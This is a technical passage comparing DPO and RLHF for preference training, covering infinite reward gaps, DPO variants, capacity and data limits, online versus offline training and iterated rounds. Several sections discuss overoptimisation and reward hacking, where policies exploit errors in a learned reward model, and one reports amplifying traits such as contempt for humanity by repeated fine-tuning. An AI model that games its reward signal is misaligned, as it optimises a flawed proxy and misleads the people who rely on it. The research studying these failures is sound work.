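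*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows why raising β doesn't limit how far the policy moves when one answer is preferred 100% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a preference requires an infinite reward gap, which is still infinite when divided by any β. The best policy therefore gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however strict the penalty. A larger β only means that the policy has to move less for a given margin.

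An experiment demonstrated the problem with three possible answers, a, b and c, and three labels: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The reference policy gave each answer the same probability, but DPO put all the probability on a at every setting of β tested. DPO also drives the probability of answers that never win to zero, and a large dataset with one label per pair will contain many such answers.

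In practice, a language model's margins stay finite. The gradient's weight is down to 0.0025 at a margin of 6, the pairs share the model's parameters, and developers usually stop after one epoch. These limits come from how long and how fast the developer trains, not from the loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Does a separate reward model avoid this?

In principle, RLHF has the same problem as DPO. Its reward model is trained with a loss of the same form, so when a pair of answers has only one label, fitting that label perfectly would require an infinite difference between their scores. RLHF's best policy would then also give the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of β.

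According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the preference data and keeps its scores finite. Suppose the trained reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one. If the reference model considered the two answers equally likely, the best policy makes the chosen one about 20 times as probable as the other at β = 1, and 2.7 times as probable at β = 3. Because the reward gap is finite, the penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

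Stopping DPO when the margin reaches 3 would give the same odds for that pair, so an underfitted reward model is not the only protection. But the KL penalty in RLHF's second stage also applies to answers that appear in no pair, because PPO calculates it on answers that the policy has just written. DPO's loss has no term for those answers. Suppose that training has accidentally raised one of them from 1% to 50%. The policy will now write it half the time, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.1 × ln 50 = 0.39 points of reward each time. PPO then pushes the answer's probability back down unless the reward model scores the answer highly enough to offset this.

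The KL penalty discourages the pursuit of a high score whether the score is deserved or comes from an error in the reward model. RLHF and DPO share a weakness in this respect, because both treat the reward fitted to the labels, explicit or implicit, as though it were the true one (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). Both methods favour an answer with a slightly higher estimated reward even if there is hardly any evidence for the estimate.

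### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Dozens of variants of DPO exist, and three of them each drop one of its main assumptions.

- **IPO** (identity preference optimisation) drops the Bradley–Terry conversion of preferences into rewards, and aims for a fixed change in the log-ratio of the two answers, 1/(2β), where DPO has no upper limit.
- **KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) drops the need for pairs: as *KTO* (2024) explains, it learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and maximises their utility where DPO maximises the likelihood of the preferences.
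- **SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model, and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, with a required lead for the chosen answer.

With β = 0.1, IPO's target is a change of 5 in the log-ratio. The log-ratio of the worked pair above rose from −2 to 4, a change of 6, so IPO would lower it slightly, while DPO would keep raising it. In the three-answer experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a large β kept IPO's policy close to the reference policy, as β is meant to do.

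*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target adds the same amount to the log-ratio of every pair, which can leave the model favouring the rejected answer. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by a log-ratio of 8 and the target is 5, the trained model still favours it by 3 when the loss reaches zero.

IPO also does not constrain the probability of answers outside the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves this with an example of three answers, only two of which appear in the pairs. The loss fixes the ratio between those two, but not their total probability, so a policy can minimise the loss while giving most of its probability to the third answer. If the reference model would never give that answer, the KL divergence is infinite. The last row of the earlier table describes another form of this problem,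 which bounding the margin does not prevent.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their original DPO runs and asked whether it was overoptimisation. The later experiments with GPT-4 as the judge found the same rise and fall as in RLHF, which suggests that it could have been. Raheja and Pochhi report from that later work that DPO can overoptimise before finishing a single epoch, so avoiding extra epochs is not enough to prevent it.

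A comparison from 2026 gives some idea of the scale. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts:

| Method | Best win rate during training | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| SignCert-PO, the method the paper proposes | 62.1% | 60.0% |

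DPO lost 3 points from its peak, while Dr. GRPO lost 35. This suggests that DPO degrades less than reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, although it also peaked lower. The evidence is thin because it covers only one small model and one task, and the DPO result is from its best setting and has no error range. Still, DPO's decline shows that removing the reward model did not fully solve the problem.

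Barla and colleagues explain why a developer may not notice this even when watching the loss on held-out pairs and stopping when it gets worse. That loss measures how well the policy ranks answers it is given, but users care about the answers it writes. In the earlier table, the loss was the same whether the chosen answer's probability had risen or had fallen almost to zero.

PEPO, the proposed remedy, limits the influence of any preference that depends on a particular part of the data. It splits the pairs into separate subsets, trains a small add-on to the model on each with a DPO-like loss, and combines the resulting policies pessimistically. Apart from a correction for each prompt, an answer's weight is the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. If three policies give an answer probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, its weight is 1%. An answer that looks good because of a few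 lucky labels will probably be in only one subset, so the policies trained on the other subsets will keep its weight low.

In the accompanying proof, DPO's guarantee depends on the data covering the answers of every policy that training might reach, which no real dataset does, while PEPO's requires coverage only of the policy one hopes to match. The proof assumes a finite list of prompts and answers, so it does not carry over directly to a language model. Barla and colleagues nevertheless report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on one with 34 billion. PEPO generates answers more slowly, because sampling exactly from the combined policy means drawing an answer from one member and often discarding it. This takes longest for prompts where the members disagree. A token-by-token approximation is also possible.

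A simpler precaution would be to choose a large β to keep the policy close to the reference model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that this can backfire in reasoning models that later train online, because conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking during online training.

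## When DPO and RLHF give the same model and when they differ

DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF, so under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same policy. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) list these conditions in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*: the developer has unlimited preference pairs sampled from the reference model, the optimiser finds the exact optimum, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the best distribution over answers. Both methods then produce π\*, the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty.

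In the church example at β = 0.1, DPO with unlimited labels would therefore raise the assertive share from 40% to 97.5%, exactly as RLHF does. If the conditions held, switching methods could not make a model more assertive, because the labels, the reference model and β would determine the assertive share.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires the best policy to favour the answers that raters favour. The KL penalty can prevent this. If the reference model were assertive only 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 would be assertive 14% of the time, although raters prefer the assertive answer 60% of the time. Both methods share this limit, because with unlimited data DPO's loss is also lowest at 14%. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as pushing the policy ever further from the reference model, but this happens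 only when the labels for a pair are unanimous. Their main experiment compares DPO-style methods with one another and doesn't include RLHF, so it can't settle whether DPO and RLHF differ when the condition fails.

### When one of the models is too limited

Real models may be unable to express the true reward or the best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a correct detailed one with a reward of 4, a detailed one containing an error with a reward of −1, and a short one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The best policy gives the correct detailed answer a probability of 97.6%.

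Now suppose the policy is too small to separate the two detailed answers and always gives them equal probability. RLHF's reward model has learned the true rewards, so the second stage uses the detailed answers' average reward, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and each one ends up with 45% probability. DPO has no rewards to average, so it matches how often raters pick a detailed answer over the short one. They do so 98% of the time for the correct answer and 27% for the flawed one, or 63% on average. That corresponds to a reward of only 0.51, so each detailed answer ends up with 38.5%.

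DPO undervalues the detailed answers because the sigmoid compresses large rewards, so a very large majority of raters counts for little more than a clear majority. RLHF's policy scores 1.20 on the objective that both methods aim to maximise, and DPO's scores 1.13.

If the reward model, rather than the policy, can't tell the two detailed answers apart, it fits the data best by giving both a reward of 0.51. RLHF then gives each of them 38.5%, however capable the policy is, while DPO with a capable policy still reaches 97.6%.

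| Reward model separates the detailed answers | Policy separates them | Correct detailed answer under RLHF | Correct detailed answer under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Yes | No | 45.0% | 38.5% |
| No | Yes | 38.5% | 97.6% |
| No | No | 38.5% | 38.5% |

Shi and colleagues prove the general versions. When only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. When only the reward model is too limited, the reverse holds. When both are too limited, the methods do equally well if the two models have the same limits, as in the last row. If one model is more expressive than the other, either method can do better.

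Fresh samples don't always improve DPO's results. In the second row, the limited policy would keep writing the two detailed answers equally often, so the average preference would stay at 63%. But when the reward model and the policy share limits, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO, because it fits the labels on answers that the current policy writes.

To test the theory, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on safety prompts and treated a public harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which the researchers attributed to a particularly poor reward model. The models are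 small by current standards, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

### Why the policy has more to learn

A large policy with a small reward model, as in InstructGPT, looks like a case where DPO should win. But a policy needs more capacity than a reward model to capture the same preferences. The reward model only scores finished answers. The policy picks one token at a time, so it has to capture how good the possible endings are after each token. For the best policy,

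$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{q(y_t)/\beta}, \qquad q(y_t) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the endings that the reference model would write after that token.

Suppose a first word can lead to a good ending, with a reward of 1, or a poor one, with a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the word's value q is 0.25 if the reference model goes on to reach the good ending 10% of the time, and 0.72 if it does so half the time. The reward model has to learn only the 1 and the 0, but the policy has to learn a different value for every token of every partial answer, and these values also depend on the reference model's probabilities. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. This may be why developers often get acceptable results from small reward models.

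### Limited data

The same difference matters when preference pairs are scarce. Suppose the true reward depends on only 10 of 10,000 features of an answer. A reward model can exploit this if its training method favours giving most features zero weight. DPO's policy can't, because its target combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, so nearly every feature matters.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token answers. With d features, of which k matter, and n pairs, the reward model's error is at most on the order of √(k ln d / n), while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. Ignoring constants, the bounds in the example are 0.03 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO with 100,000 pairs. With 10 million pairs they are 0.003 and 0.001, so they no longer show an advantage for the reward model. The proof therefore shows an advantage only when data is scarce, and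 it assumes a sparse estimator that developers don't normally use for reward models. In a more ordinary test with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the separate reward model still outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

A reward model contains no information beyond the labels that trained it, and sampling from the policy adds none, so it isn't obvious why a reward model can help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations and found most support for one based on the gap between generating and verifying. Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, so a simple checker can be learned from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple checker, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

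If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where checking is as hard as writing. The advantage also depends on what is easy to check. A reader can tell from the wording whether an answer about the church hedges, but checking the date takes research. A simple reward model might therefore quickly learn the raters' preference for assertive wording but little about accuracy.

Even unlimited labels do not guarantee that DPO and RLHF give the same model if some answers never appear in the pairs. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary of the main theorem in *The Importance of Online Data*, online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's answers, while DPO needs broader coverage. The paper proposes a hybrid, HyPO, which applies DPO's loss to the offline pairs but calculates a KL penalty on fresh samples. HyPO's guarantee also needs only the weaker coverage.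 Since the fresh samples need no labels, some of the benefit of online training may come from detecting where the policy has drifted.

### Early comparisons and the tuning of PPO

The first DPO paper reported that DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that comparison started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs, so PPO was optimising against a relatively weak reward signal. They report that *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks once PPO used normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy.

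*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested four factors separately and found that the quality of the preference data mattered most, followed by the choice of algorithm, the quality of the reward model and, last, the use of prompts targeted at particular skills. The best results came from combining a strong synthetic dataset with PPO and a large reward model. Larger reward models considerably improved mathematics but made only a marginal difference elsewhere. Developers would therefore usually gain more from finding better preference pairs than from switching from DPO to PPO.

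The common objection that these comparisons mostly measure how well PPO was tuned is largely correct for the early results in DPO's favour. But tuning can also make PPO's advantage look larger than it is. If the tuning includes updating the reference model to follow the policy, the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the starting model, so PPO isn't solving the same problem as DPO with a fixed reference model. A fair comparison would put the same limit on how far each method can move from the starting model.

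The objection doesn't apply to comparisons between offline and online DPO, which involve no PPO. It also doesn't explain a finding in Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) that policies trained offline were better at picking the preferred answer in a pair, while those trained online were better at writing answers. The researchers also found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the performance gap by itself, and they stressed the role of sampling from the current policy.

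### Fresh samples or a different loss?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the loss from the effect of using newly written answers by changing one at a time, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model. Offline DPO used answers that the starting model had written before training. Semi-online DPO replaced the model that writes the answers with the latest version after a fixed number of updates, and online DPO did so after every update. GRPO was also fully online but used a reinforcement learning loss. One set of runs trained on mathematics problems, where a program judged the answers, and another on ordinary user requests, where a public reward model scored them.

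| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests. Going from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO's loss with GRPO's lowered the Math500 score by 0.6 points and the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.9, but raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9. Using fresh samples had a larger effect than changing the loss on all three benchmarks.

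Two other results from the mathematics runs support this. Training with answers refreshed only every 100 updates gave a score of 58.9 on Math500, about the same as online DPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues combined the DPO and GRPO losses in one run, neither the reward nor the spread of the model's token probabilities changed substantially.

In some runs the reference model changed along with the policy, so fresh responses may not account for the whole gain. Similar benchmark scores also don't show that online DPO and GRPO produce the same policy, since two models can win equally often with different styles. Results from other models vary. Shi and colleagues report that Swamy and colleagues found little benefit from making DPO online in tests on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, possibly because the policy was too small.

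In the Llama experiment, the same judge labelled the offline and online pairs. A developer who has only a fixed set of human labels needs to train a reward model to label new answers, so the online version adds both new samples and a separate reward model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They trained Pythia 2.8B on public preference pairs relabelled by a gold reward model, which also judged the final answers. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%. Iterated DPO, which used a preference model trained on the same pairs to label new answers over three rounds, reached 72.7%.

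The paper's own method, DP3O, trains the separate preference model but generates no new answers. It uses the preference model's estimates to soften the original labels, so a pair with one label might get a target of 80% rather than 100%. DP3O won 68.0% of comparisons, about halfway between offline and iterated DPO. The separate model probably helps because it doesn't fit noise in the labels. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the DPO policy could memorise them all, while the reward model built on the same network predicted them no better than chance.

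| Share of labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterated DPO, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Fresh samples stop being an advantage when the preference model that judges them is too inaccurate. With 45% of its training labels flipped, the preference model had almost no signal to learn from, and iterated DPO trained on that model's mistakes three times.

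These experiments suggest that fresh samples explain most of the gap when the offline pairs already have labels from a good judge. When a developer has only the original labels, the separate reward model may explain about as much of the gap as fresh samples do. That estimate comes from one experiment on a small model, so it is a rough guide at best. The loss has the smallest and least consistent effect.

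### Memory, computing cost and stability

Online DPO loses much of offline DPO's savings in memory and computing because it needs a judge and has to generate answers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 and iterated DPO 2.67. Online DPO still uses less memory than GRPO, because each update uses two answers per prompt, while GRPO usually needs a larger group. Semi-online training can generate the answers for many updates in parallel, which helps when generation is slow.

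Generation is especially slow for agents that search the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter search agent. Each update took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees. They then trained an agent of the same size with SFT and offline DPO, and list its search cost during training as zero. That figure excludes the live searches needed to collect the training examples, although other developers can now reuse that data for free. The offline-trained agent beat WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. This shows that offline training can be competitive, but the two agents used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

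DPO's reputation for stability comes mostly from offline use on ordinary chat data. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and reduced the problem by raising a small constant in the optimiser that limits updates when gradients are near zero. On user requests, training was too unstable to use when they refreshed the answers only every 100 updates. PPO has more settings to get wrong, and GRPO became less stable when its loss was divided by answer length.

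A low β can also be riskier for offline DPO. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model had to produce audio settings in a fixed format. Models trained with offline DPO at low β often broke the format, while those trained with GRPO followed it every time, even with no KL penalty. GRPO's reward function helped by giving −1 to any badly formatted answer, whereas offline DPO had no such check on answers missing from its preference pairs.

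## Repeated rounds of preference training

A reward model is trained on answers from one version of the policy but then scores answers from a later version, which it may misjudge. Developers can address this by collecting new answers from the later version, having raters label them, and training again. Each round can correct errors in the reward model, but it can also push the policy further towards whatever the raters favour, even if their preferences stay the same. Which effect is stronger depends on how the developer sets up the rounds.

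### The loop and its design choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out iterated RLHF as an algorithm. One round goes as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge labels the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the new pairs, or on the new pairs together with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer decides what to optimise: the newest reward model alone, or a combination of all the reward models so far.
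5. The developer picks a starting point for the policy, which can be the SFT model, the last round's policy or a blend of the two.
6. PPO trains the policy, and the next round begins.

There is one more choice, which is whether the KL penalty keeps referring to the SFT model or moves to the latest policy.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used an early version of this loop in 2022. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai's team wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where there was little data, and restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round.

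Iterated DPO replaces PPO with DPO but usually keeps a separate scorer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version in which the policy generates eight answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair. Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch.

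Methods also differ in what judges the answers. Self-rewarding models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, score their own answers. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used two judges in turn on mathematics problems. At first, an answer counted as correct if it matched GPT-4o's. Later in training, it counted as correct if it matched the model's own most common answer. This order worked better than the reverse, presumably because the model's most common answer is more often right once the model has improved.

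Developers of released models combine these methods. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the Ling team at Ant Group, describes alternating cycles of SFT and DPO in which the best model so far helps to refine the data for the next cycle. Partway through, the team noticed that answers were poorly organised and often ignored formatting instructions, so it added a DPO phase aimed only at format. When the team sampled extra answers to prompts it had already used, performance fell slightly, and it advises putting the effort into new prompts instead.

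### How rounds compound

Suppose that the reward stays the same, and that the developer resets the reference model to the latest policy after each round. The first round's best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and normalises. The second round multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y)\,\big(e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)^k \;=\; \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

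which is the best policy for a single round at β/k. Ten cautious rounds at β = 1 end in the same place as one loose round at β = 0.1.

In the church example, the assertive answer starts with odds of 0.4 to 0.6, and each round at β = 1 multiplies those odds by 1.5:

| Rounds completed | Assertive share, reference reset each round | KL divergence from the original model | Assertive share, reference fixed |
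|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.020 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.081 | 50% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.174 | 50% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 0.788 | 50% |

If the reference model stays fixed and the optimiser reaches the optimum, later rounds don't change the policy, because the optimal policy is the same in every round. This is true whether each round restarts from the SFT model or continues from the previous round's model.

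With a moving reference, the assertive share can keep rising past the raters' 60%. Their labels record which of two answers they prefer, and that preference is the same whether the policy asserts 40% of the time or 90%. The share would stop rising only if raters became indifferent between the two wordings, and it would fall only if they came to prefer the hedge.

The drift is also easy to miss if a developer checks only the policy's divergence from the latest reference. That divergence is about 0.02 in each of the first three rounds, but by the end of the third, the policy's divergence from the original model is 0.174, nearly three times the sum of the three steps.

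An appendix to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that this loop, when solved exactly, brings the policy closer to the optimal policy in every round that changes it. This is reassuring if the reward is right. But in the church example, the policy with the highest reward never hedges, so the loop is guaranteed to remove the hedge.

### What real rounds change

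The derivation assumes exact optimisation and an unchanging reward, and real training has neither. One departure makes the compounding faster. Suppose a reward model has learned the raters' 60 to 40 preference for assertive wording perfectly, so it scores assertive answers 0.405 higher than hedged ones. PPO would use that difference directly, but iterated DPO uses the scores only to pick the best and worst answers. If eight answers differ only in wording and the model's assertive share is 40%, both kinds appear among the eight for 98% of prompts. For those prompts, the best answer is always assertive and the worst is always hedged. The new labels therefore favour assertive wording unanimously, and unanimous labels put no upper limit on DPO's margin.

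Real answers differ in many other ways, so wording would determine which answer is preferred in only some of the pairs. Soft labels, like those in DP3O, would also reduce the problem.

Repeated rounds supply fresh answers, which is the main benefit that the derivation leaves out. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) study training with the same KL-penalised objective on answers checked by a program. They show that extra epochs on a fixed set of answers can't make up for good answers missing from it. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, it takes about 100 samples per solution. If a first round raises that rate to 7%, the second round needs only about 14. Repeated rounds can therefore find answers that a single round would probably never have sampled.

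But a moving reference also carries mistakes forward, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out. Suppose the first batch of labels in the church example happens to favour the assertive answer 75 to 25, and later batches return to 60 to 40. The assertive share is then 67% after the first round instead of 50%, and 82% after three rounds instead of 69%. With a fixed reference and new labels, the second round would bring the share back to 50%.

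Despite this risk, updating the reference can produce a better model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that updating the reference each round beat keeping it fixed by a large margin. This may be partly because the updated model could move further from its starting point. Three rounds at β = 0.1 with resets have the same optimum as a fixed reference at β = 0.033, so a fair test would give the fixed reference a smaller β. But a smaller β wasn't always better. With resets, β = 0.1 gave the strongest model, ahead of both 0.01 and 0.5, and the variety of the model's solutions fell quickly.

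### Restarting the policy or carrying it forward

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested what happens to a personality trait when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. In their DPO experiments, they first gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. In each later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one, without a judge evaluating them. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait.

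When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, the traits could grow reliably, and in some runs they reached an extreme. They mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large data set, and its growth stopped after the second cycle.

Exact optimisation would not have produced this difference. If the latest model's odds of showing the trait are twice the original model's, then in pairs where only one answer shows the trait, that answer is chosen two times out of three. At β = 0.1, one of the settings the researchers used, DPO's optimum would multiply the reference model's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A restarted run would end at 1,024 times the original odds and a continued run at 2,048 times. Both are extreme.

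The restarted runs evidently stopped far short of that. When training is this incomplete, the number of updates limits how far the policy moves more than β does. Each restarted run moves the policy roughly the same distance from the same starting point, while each continued run adds to the movement from earlier runs. The number of rounds therefore matters, even if it shouldn't according to the formula.

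The researchers also ran repeated SFT, restarting from the original model each time, and rarely saw amplification. In one set of experiments, on free-form documents, it occurred in 12 of 270 runs. They conclude that limiting continual training may be an effective defence. However, the labels in their DPO setup always point away from the original model, which is harsher than most real feedback because users who dislike an extreme trait would eventually stop choosing it.

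### Overoptimisation across rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds eliminate overoptimisation or only delay it. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model; theirs had 7 billion parameters. The policy was Pythia-410M, and the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, they collected labels on answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy for five epochs and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds of each variant, with eight random seeds for all but one variant, which had four seeds.

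The experiments used a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200, the total penalty is only 0.02 points of reward, so it barely constrained the policy. This makes overoptimisation easy to observe, and probably worse than in a run with an ordinary penalty.

Repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, falling below zero. By the fourth round, variants that restarted the policy from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at that divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed but did not close, and most variants gained little after the third round. In every round, the distribution of proxy scores still drifted away from that of the gold scores at high divergence.

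Training the reward model on all the pairs collected so far gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this variant had about 4,000 pairs while the others had 1,000, so it may have done better because it had more labels, not because it mixed rounds. Training on a mix of 1,000 old and new pairs did only slightly better than training on the newest pairs alone.

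The newest 1,000 pairs alone gave much better results than the first round's 1,000. Both reward models had the same number of labels, and both policies started from the SFT model, but the later pairs contained answers from an already optimised policy, including the kinds of answer that had exploited the earlier reward model. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that fresh answers help by themselves.

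Averaging the scores of the reward models from every round, or averaging their weights, did about as well as using only the newest one. Taking the average or the lowest score worked considerably better with the 160-million-parameter proxies, where it did nearly as well as training on all the data.

Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice of starting policy. Continuing from the last round's policy was the worst, at least when the reward model trained on the constant-size sample. That policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy too narrow to produce enough different answers to learn from. This limits how much a better reward model can help, because it can only reward answers that the policy produces.

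Blending the weights of the last round's starting and final policies was a compromise. Results improved steadily over the rounds, but the runs that had overoptimised most badly did not recover.

A drawback of restarting is that each round discards what the previous policy learned and keeps only the data. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might catch up after more rounds or with larger reward models. Their models are very small by current standards, and real raters are less consistent than a gold model. If those raters reward a fault, more labels would only train the proxy to reward it more reliably.

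### Rounds without new labels

New labels are what allowed the reward models in that experiment to improve. Many versions of iterated DPO have none after the start. One is the version that Zhang and colleagues compared with offline DPO. Its results by round show how much depended on the preference model that judged the new answers. The figures are win rates against the SFT model's answers, according to the gold reward model:

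| Training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 53.4% | 24.4% |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 57.6% | 18.7% |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% |

With clean labels, the first round hardly beat the SFT model, and iterated DPO overtook offline DPO only in the third round. Each round used a different third of the prompts, so that the total matched offline DPO's. The rise from 53% to 84% therefore reflects both repetition and training on three times as many prompts, and is little help in predicting what a fourth round over the same prompts would add.

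With 45% of labels flipped, every round made the policy worse. A judge that picked answers at random would have left the policy near 50%, so this judge's errors must have been systematic. Choosing the best and worst of eight answers probably made this worse, because it selects the answers on which the judge's bias is strongest. Retraining the judge on new labels during the loop gives some chance of detecting such a bias.

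### When chosen and rejected answers become alike

A model that trains repeatedly on its own judgments of its answers can also stop learning. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how training self-rewarding models improves the rejected answers along with the chosen ones, which shrinks the contrast the models learn from.

Repeated DPO can stall when the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, but the parameter changes that make one more likely also make the other more likely, so the two pushes almost cancel. The weight on each pair doesn't cause the stall, because at the start of a round with a reset reference, every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5.

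The labels also become less reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers differ in reward by 0.1, the better one gets only 52.5% of the labels. Out of 1,000 such labels, 525 favor the better answer and 475 favor the worse one, a net difference of 50. Training on these pairs can also do harm, because similar pairs are the ones that cause likelihood displacement.

When answers are simply right or wrong, preference pairs run out. In the method that Jiao and colleagues used for mathematics, a pair needs one answer that agrees with the majority and one that doesn't. If the policy gives its most common answer 99% of the time, eight samples will all agree for 92% of such prompts, leaving no pair to train on. The model therefore stops learning once its answers become consistent, even if they are wrong.

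One fix is to choose prompts on which the model's answers still vary. For problems with definite answers, *Every FLOP Counts* reports that the Ling team took its pairs from those within a range of success rates, for example 20% to 60%. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, eight samples will almost always include both right and wrong answers.

Other fixes take the two answers from different sources. Wang and colleagues cite Temporal Self-Rewarding, which separates the chosen and rejected answers by using past and future versions of the model, and CREAM, which adds a consistency term to steady the model's judgements. Their own method, DRIFT, takes its rejected answers from real conversations in which users were dissatisfied with a chatbot's reply. About 12% of the conversations in their data set showed dissatisfaction, compared with 5% that showed satisfaction. In each round, the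 current model writes a new answer to the same request, and DPO trains the model to prefer it to the reply the user disliked.

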